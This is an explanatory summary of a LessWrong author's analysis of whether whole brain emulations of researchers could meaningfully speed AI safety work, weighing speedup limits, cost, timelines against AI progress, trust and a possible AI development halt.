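If a researcher at normal speed spends 10 per cent of the time waiting for things that emulation doesn't speed up, going from 100× to 1,000× adds less than a year of progress per calendar year. In that year, the 1,000× emulation would think for about nine subjective years and wait for the other 991, unless it slowed down or paused. A week-long training run would last 35 subjective days at 5× and 19 subjective years at 1,000×.

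While an experiment runs, an emulation could work on something else or think harder about which experiments it needs. Theoretical work might involve very little waiting. But a researcher who tests ideas on real AI systems could easily spend half the project waiting for results, in which case even infinite speed would only double the pace. More computing power for the experiments would help such a researcher more than a faster brain would.

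### Whether 5× would be enough to matter

Waiting wastes a much smaller share of a 5× speedup than of a millionfold one. If 10 per cent of a project is waiting that can't be sped up, an emulation running at 5× could do 3.6 years' work in one year, without having to divide the project among several people. A small group of people with rare skills could also do far more as emulations than in their own bodies, and copying them would multiply that further.

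The price is a serious objection. At $8,000 per subjective hour, the emulation costs 40 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. At 1×, it costs 200 times as much. Hiring more people would be far cheaper wherever other people could do the work. The case for emulation therefore depends on particular people being irreplaceable or on time being very short.

A stronger objection is that AI systems will probably do the work first. Max Schons, a co-author of the brain emulation report, guesses that the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s, but says this could be off by 20 to 50 years. The LessWrong author expects AI that matches people at most mental work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The author thinks an emulation would take about another year even with that AI's help, because laboratories would still have to grow neurons, test the method on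 mice, and slice and scan a human brain. By then, the 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needed 8 to 16 chips.

The author admits that the comparison is not quite fair, since a copy of a model and a person are not equivalent workers. It also leaves out trust, which is the reason for wanting emulated people. But the author is not persuaded that they would be more trustworthy than AI models. Small chemical changes alter a person's mood and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone drunk or mentally ill. Developers can also inspect and test an AI model more thoroughly than they could a copied brain.

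Emulation research could make the problem worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that a partly finished project would mostly give AI developers new ideas from the brain. The LessWrong author thinks this effect is tiny, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

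The author thinks emulated researchers have the best chance if governments halt further AI development for long enough to build them. The author's rough guess is a 1 per cent chance that this happens and that emulations are useful during the halt. Speed would then matter a great deal. If the halt lasted two years and the first emulation took one year to build, the emulation would have one year to work. If 10 per cent of a human researcher's time went to waiting that could not be sped up, the emulation would make 3.6 years of progress in that year at 5× and 9.2 years at 100×.
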